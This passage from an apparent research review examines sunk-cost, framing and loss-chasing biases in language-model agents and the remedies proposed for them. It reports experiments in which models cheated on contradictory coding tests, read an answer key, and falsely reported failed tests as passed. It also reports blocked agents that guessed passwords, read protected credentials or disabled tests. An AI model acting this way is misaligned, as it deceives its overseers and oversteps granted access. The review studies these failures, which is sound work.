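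This is not evidence of a lasting mood, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that the directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the current stretch of text, and found no persistent emotional state. A record of failures in the conversation, such as a history of dead-end searches, can still affect each new step without any stored feeling.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied failure more directly in *Breaking Bad*. They built a direction from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, such as tuning a piano or recovering data, with no examples of cheating. When they told models how many times a fix had failed, activity along this direction rose with the number of failures and levelled off at about ten. Changing the test's running time in seconds, which was given in the same message, had no comparable effect.

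They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task whose tests contradicted each other, with instructions not to edit the tests. In runs where the model cheated, activity along the "going badly" direction rose from 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the total size of the activations over the ten turns before it cheated. It barely rose in the other runs. There was no threshold for cheating, since 73 percent of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which other runs cheated.

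Steering changed how often the model cheated. A negative push is away from "going badly":

| Push, as a share of activation size | Cheating, first task | Cheating, second task |
|---|---|---|
| −50% | 0% | |
| −25% | 39% | |
| None | 97% | 41% |
| +12.5% | | 75% |
| +25% | | 87% |

At −25 percent, the model still identified the contradiction between the tests but kept trying honest fixes for longer. At −50 percent, it did not cheat, but it often reported that failed tests had passed, which was no better. At +25 percent, it gave up on honest fixes sooner. In this task, a stronger sense that things were going badly led the model to abandon its approach, which is the opposite of escalation of commitment in humans.

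The pushes were about ten times as large as the natural rise, so that rise probably explains only part of the cheating. The pattern was weaker in Gemma 4 31B, and in GPT-OSS-20B the activity was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat.

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, without any steering. The model then expressed more frustration and broke more rules, and the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Frustration may not be the cause, because the rejections were also evidence that the model's answers were wrong, which is a reason to look for help elsewhere. Training the model on its own narrated solutions later reduced both the frustration and the rule breaking, even with the same conversation history. This suggests that the history alone does not determine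 the response.

Another candidate is the model's estimate of whether its approach will work. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used scripted conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They used Qwen3-8B's activations before and after a successful guess to build a direction for being on the right track. On mathematics problems, pushing the model's activations up this direction made it persist with its current approach, and pushing them down made it backtrack and try others.

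The estimate can respond to things unrelated to success. When Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer a particular word, using that word as a name in a program raised the measured estimate and led the models to explain their code less. An agent that persists too long may therefore be overestimating its prospects without giving weight to what it has spent. Researchers could test this by varying past effort while keeping the evidence about the next step the same, then checking whether the measured estimate and the decision to continue both change.

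These experiments on failure show that failures can affect cheating and that an internal estimate of progress can affect persistence. None of them measured permitted bets, so they don't show whether a run of losses makes an agent raise its stake. The sunk cost and realization results in short prompts don't show this either, because the models read about a loss and had not gone through a series of their own.

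## Delegating consequential choices

The evidence supports limiting how people delegate to AI agents more than it supports a general refusal to delegate. Models show only some of the human patterns, and people make some of the same mistakes more often than models do. The clearest danger is an agent that pursues a target and can keep committing money after losses. Some remedies have reduced the problem in games and short prompts, but apparently no one has tested any of them on a real budget.

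### Four premises and their weak points

The argument for restricting delegation runs as follows:

1. Language models make human-like errors when a choice involves losses.
2. They still make these errors when they act over many steps.
3. The errors harm the person who delegates the choice.
4. The alternative, usually a person making the choice, is better.

The first premise holds for some patterns but not others. It is weakest for sunk cost. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, the effect was exactly zero in most conditions, and with 160 answers per condition, even a 3 percent tendency to continue the failing project would probably have shown up. The prompt made the right answer almost obvious, but most estimates of loss aversion in recent models are also close to neutral. The premise is strongest for framing, where loss wording moved all six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested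 towards the gamble.

Agents do stay with failing approaches in long tasks, which supports the second premise, but this may not be the sunk cost error. An agent can also persist because it is continuing the pattern in its record, or because nobody has told it that it may stop. The person who delegated the task loses the same money whatever the cause, so the persistence is still a problem. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since telling an agent to ignore sunk costs does little if they are not why it persists.

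An agent that gambles when it is behind may be doing what its objective rewards, as with the debtor who must repay the full sum tonight. A cautious agent would serve a user badly if that user needed to reach a target. The claim that such gambling is harmful therefore can't be assessed until the objective is stated. Persistence can also cause a different kind of harm. When Chen and colleagues blocked coding agents with obstacles that only a person could remove, some agents guessed passwords, read protected credentials or disabled the tests they had to pass. Every such attempt the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

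The fourth premise requires a comparison with people, who are often more biased than models, most clearly about sunk costs. The comparison on framing favours neither people nor models, because the six models' gaps range from 27 to 79 percentage points, with some below and some above the 50-point gap among people in the original disease problem.

### People deciding with and without a model

A person can also keep the decision and ask a model for advice. In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies behavioural science to public policy, tested this by randomly assigning 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States to four groups (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). The first group had no AI, the second could choose to consult Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the third had to consult it before answering. The fourth also had to consult it, but BIT had instructed the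 model to ask reflective questions instead of giving answers.

In the sunk cost question, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting. They had paid either the full $300 fee or a $30 deposit with $270 still to pay, and neither payment was refundable. A library then offered a better room for free. Without AI, about 23 percent kept the hotel after paying the deposit and about 52 percent after paying the full fee, a gap of 29 points. In the group that had to consult the model, the gap was 16 points. The other two AI groups did not differ significantly from the group without AI.

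The two versions also differ in how much the hotel will still cost, $270 in one and nothing in the other, so part of the 29-point gap may be a sensible response to price. But the library was free and better in both versions, so the half who kept the hotel after paying the full fee chose the worse room.

Required consultation affected other biases too:

| Effect | No AI | Had to consult the model |
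|---|---|---|
| Extra share choosing the worse of two routes after bad luck on the better one | 32 points | 10 points |
| Shift in the median estimate of daily US births caused by an arbitrary number | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| Fall in the share choosing a cheap subscription when an inferior "decoy" appeared beside the expensive one | 10 points | 30 points |

The last row shows advice making a bias worse. When BIT itself tried the question, the model could correctly explain that the decoy pushes people towards the expensive subscription, and then recommend that subscription as the most logical choice.

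BIT then removed the AI and asked participants whether they would see a film with terrible reviews, either with a ticket already bought or without one. The sunk cost effect did not differ significantly in size between the groups, so there was no sign that the benefit lasted. This question has the same flaw as the first, because going is free for someone who already holds a ticket. One short session is also a weak test of whether people can learn from a model.

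Uneven dropout makes all these results less certain. Of those who started in the group without AI, 94 percent finished, compared with 70 percent in the group that had to consult the model and 65 percent in the reflective group. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

### A project budget behind target

Suppose a company gives an agent £1 million to develop a product, with a target of £1.2 million in sales. The agent has spent £600,000 on an ambitious design that keeps failing its tests. It has three options for the remaining £400,000:

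| Option | Result | Average amount the company ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Keeps £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Build a simple version | Sales of £500,000 for certain | £500,000 |
| Continue the ambitious design | 30% chance of £1.2 million in sales, otherwise nothing | £360,000 |

If the company wants the highest average result, the agent should build the simple version. The £600,000 has already been spent in every row, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Each of the following pressures could still push the agent towards the ambitious design.

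Suppose a contractor runs the agent and will receive £100,000 if sales reach £1.2 million. Continuing with the ambitious design is worth £30,000 on average to the contractor, while the other options are worth nothing. Continuing costs the company £140,000 on average compared with the simple version, before any bonus. An agent that continues is serving the contractor's interests, so the remedy is to change the contract rather than correct a bias in the agent. If the contractor instead received 10 percent of what the company ends up with, the contractor would get £50,000 on average from the simple version and £36,000 from the ambitious design. Adding a target bonus of more than about £47,000 to that share would make the ambitious design the better choice for the contractor again.

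If the prompt asks the agent to choose its own target, it might aim to recover the original £1 million, even though nobody rewards it for doing so. Only the ambitious design can recover that much. In the investment game that Lee and colleagues used, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash together picked the gamble with the longest odds and the widest range of outcomes in 32 to 36 percent of decisions when they weren't asked to set a target, and in 39 to 44 percent when they were.

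The agent's log contains months of failed tests and proposed repairs for the ambitious design, so proposing one more repair is an easy next step. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* found that a record of dead ends made most models somewhat less likely to change strategy. The log may also contain a manager's opinion that the ambitious design will work. When users in the same study suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, accuracy fell by 42 to 44 points in two GPT-5.6 models, but there was no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Sonnet 4.6.

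The effect of wording a report in terms of losses depends on what the report compares. "A certain loss of £500,000, or a 30 percent chance of no loss" could make continuing more attractive, as in the disease problem. "A 70 percent chance that the ambitious design fails", with no alternative beside it, would probably make the agent more cautious, as in the experiments on advice. A reasoning model given the full table should mostly follow the averages. Even under the 1992 value function, without probability weighting, the simple version scores higher when losses are measured from the original £1 million. With amounts in thousands of pounds, its value is −534, compared with −656 for the ambitious design.

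These pressures would often occur together, but the experiments mostly varied them one at a time, so they do not show whether the effects add up.

### Which remedies have been tested

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| State that the objective is expected value | Tested in a slot-machine game, with the best action also stated |
| Fix the stake in advance | Tested in the same game |
| Fix a stopping rule in advance | Inference |
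| State both the chance of success and the chance of failure | Tested on requests for advice |
| Ask in both wordings and compare the answers | Inference from tests of framing |
| Train against sensitivity to gain and loss wording | Inference; researchers have tested steering against other kinds of framing |
| Train a model to weigh the costs of acting and handing over | Tested, with the chance of being right supplied |
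| Use a reviewer that sees only future costs | Inference |

Lee and colleagues tested the first remedy by telling five models that the slot machine had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was best. Each model could bet up to $70 a round and played 100 games with and without this instruction:

| Model | Bankrupt without the instruction | Bankrupt with it |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 82% | 47% |
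| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% |

Across the five models, the average gap in bankruptcy rates between free and fixed bets fell from 22.0 to 8.2 percentage points. LLaMA still went bankrupt in nearly half its games. The instruction gave the models both the objective and the answer, so the test does not show what effect the objective alone would have.

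The exact wording of an objective matters. Asking models to maximise their reward did not narrow the gap, and Bini and colleagues' "rational investor" prompt raised rational answers by only a few points. For the project, a developer could tell the agent to maximise the average amount the company ends up with, and specify that reaching £1.2 million has no extra value. A capable model could then work out the rest from the table.

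Fixing the stake had a larger effect on LLaMA. When Lee and colleagues repeated their comparison of betting rules, LLaMA went bankrupt in 6 percent of games with fixed bets and 82 percent with revisable bets. Gemma's rates were 1 and 15 percent. However, LLaMA bet in only 56 of its 100 fixed-bet games and Gemma in only 21, so much of the reduction in bankruptcies came from not playing. A fixed stake can also be too large. Gemini went bankrupt in two thirds of its games when every bet had to be $50.

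The company could release the money in stages and stop paying for the ambitious design if it fails a particular test. Models often raised targets they had set themselves, which suggests that software or a person outside the agent should enforce the rule. But a company that stops automatically may abandon the design just after a discovery that makes it worth finishing, so someone needs the authority to change the rule when the prospects change.

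### Wording, steering and training

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of advice, stating both probabilities nearly removed the effect of wording. The company can likewise have every report state both the 30 percent chance of success and the 70 percent chance of failure.

Another approach is to ask the question in both wordings and have a person check any case where the answers differ. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, this would have flagged about a third of the cases. Some would be false alarms, since repeated answers to the same wording also differ at times. The comparison would also miss errors that appear under both wordings because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a model can give bad advice consistently.

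Another option is to tell the agent to look for evidence against its current view. Xiao and Yu tested this after users had suggested wrong answers. The instruction raised accuracy by 30 points for GLM-5 and 23 for Qwen3-Next, but lowered it by 10.5 points for MiniMax M2.5, even though that model opened more of the opposing documents. Developers would therefore have to test it on the model they plan to use.

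In *Framing Matters* (May 2026), Hwang, Kim and colleagues try to reduce a model's sensitivity to framing by steering its internal activity while it answers, without retraining it. Their framings emphasise different values, describe the consequences as near or distant, or make an option more vivid, rather than presenting outcomes as gains or losses. The scenarios cover moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between social roles.

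The method first adds a prompt asking the model to step back and rely on its core values. It then changes the activations h in two steps:

h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − Σ (h* · vᵢ)vᵢ

The direction w comes from the model's activations when it is asked what values guide its decisions, and α sets the strength of the push. The four directions vᵢ are those along which the activations change most when time horizon and vividness vary. The second step removes the activations' components along these four directions.

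The table shows how often the model's choice changed when the framing changed:

| Model | No remedy | Instruction to be objective | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

Steering helped all three models, while the instruction made them much less stable. With the instruction, their answers differed about half the time, as often as two random choices between two options would. However, Zhang and colleagues' instruction to focus on the underlying probabilities reduced changes in advice, which suggests that the result depends on the model, the task and the wording of the instruction.

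Framing did not cause all of the original changes, since ordinary rewording changed 11 to 23 percent of choices on average, depending on the model and the type of framing it was compared with. Some of the framings may also have altered the facts. For example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which could reasonably change a decision about removing it. Hwang and colleagues did not test whether steering reduces the effect of gain and loss wording. A company can also use steering only on a model whose activations it can access.

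Actual training has worked on a related problem. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied when a model should act on its own prediction and when it should hand the case to a person. If a handover costs c_h and a wrong action costs c_w, the model should act only when its chance of being right is above

1 − c_h / c_w

If an error is four times as bad as a handover, acting is better than handing over only when accuracy is above 75 percent. Without special instructions, the eight models applied very different thresholds. GPT-5 mini was as likely to act as to hand over at about 53 percent accuracy, and GPT-5 nano at 91 percent.

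At the 75 percent threshold, Qwen3.5 9B initially made the right decision 62 percent of the time. Stating the costs or turning on extended reasoning made little difference on its own, but doing both raised this to 79 percent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained the model on worked examples that calculated the expected cost. The trained model made only one error, on a case exactly at the threshold, and it also applied the rule to film recommendations, which it had not been trained on.

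However, each prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. When the researchers removed these figures, the trained model made up its own, and its decisions were right less often, about 84 percent of the time. Training therefore taught it to apply a rule to a known probability. For the project budget, the difficult part is estimating the ambitious design's 30 percent chance of success.

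### Handing the decision to a reviewer

A handover is worthwhile only if the reviewer is good enough. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a rule for a junior agent that can pass its task to a more senior one. The junior compares the future cost of each option and should hand over if

b < q − γ/L + C/L

Here b is the junior's estimate of its own chance of being right, q is the senior's chance of being right, γ is the cost of the handover, L is the cost of an error, and C is what the junior would still have to spend to finish alone, and no term includes what it has already spent.

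Suppose a wrong decision about the project costs £140,000, a review costs £5,000 and the agent's remaining work costs £2,000. If the reviewer is right 90 percent of the time, the agent should hand over the decision whenever it is less than about 88 percent sure. That threshold falls to about 68 percent if the reviewer is right only 70 percent of the time. A human reviewer with a strong sunk cost bias would be right less often, which means a lower q, so whether the fourth premise holds can depend on the reviewer.

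A handover option only helps if agents use it. Chen and colleagues' handover tool greatly reduced wasted effort on average, but Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used it. For that model, they added a monitor that prompted a review of the remaining work once there was enough evidence of an obstacle. With the monitor, the model's success rate after the obstacle was removed rose from 7.6 to 21.8 percent. However, 35.7 percent of the handover reports only partly described what the agent had done and checked.

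A reviewer that sees only future costs would receive the three options without the £600,000 or the long log. Telling it that another agent did the work would probably not be enough. That label made no detectable difference in Xiao and Yu's tests, and the record would still contain everything that pointed towards the dead end. The reviewer should also be free to disagree, because the two o4-mini peers that had to decide jointly nearly always kept funding the failing division.

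The reviewer still needs to see the results of the failed tests, because they are evidence about the chance of success, but not the parts of the history that encourage continuing. The ambitious design is the better option if its chance of success is above about 42 percent, so an agent that reported 45 percent instead of 30 in its summary would lead even a perfectly rational reviewer to continue. A separate person or model should estimate the chance from the test results.

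Researchers could test this remedy by giving all reviewers the same test results and future costs and varying whether they also see the £600,000 and the full log. Some of the projects would need to be worth finishing, because a reviewer that always stops would look unbiased if every project were failing.
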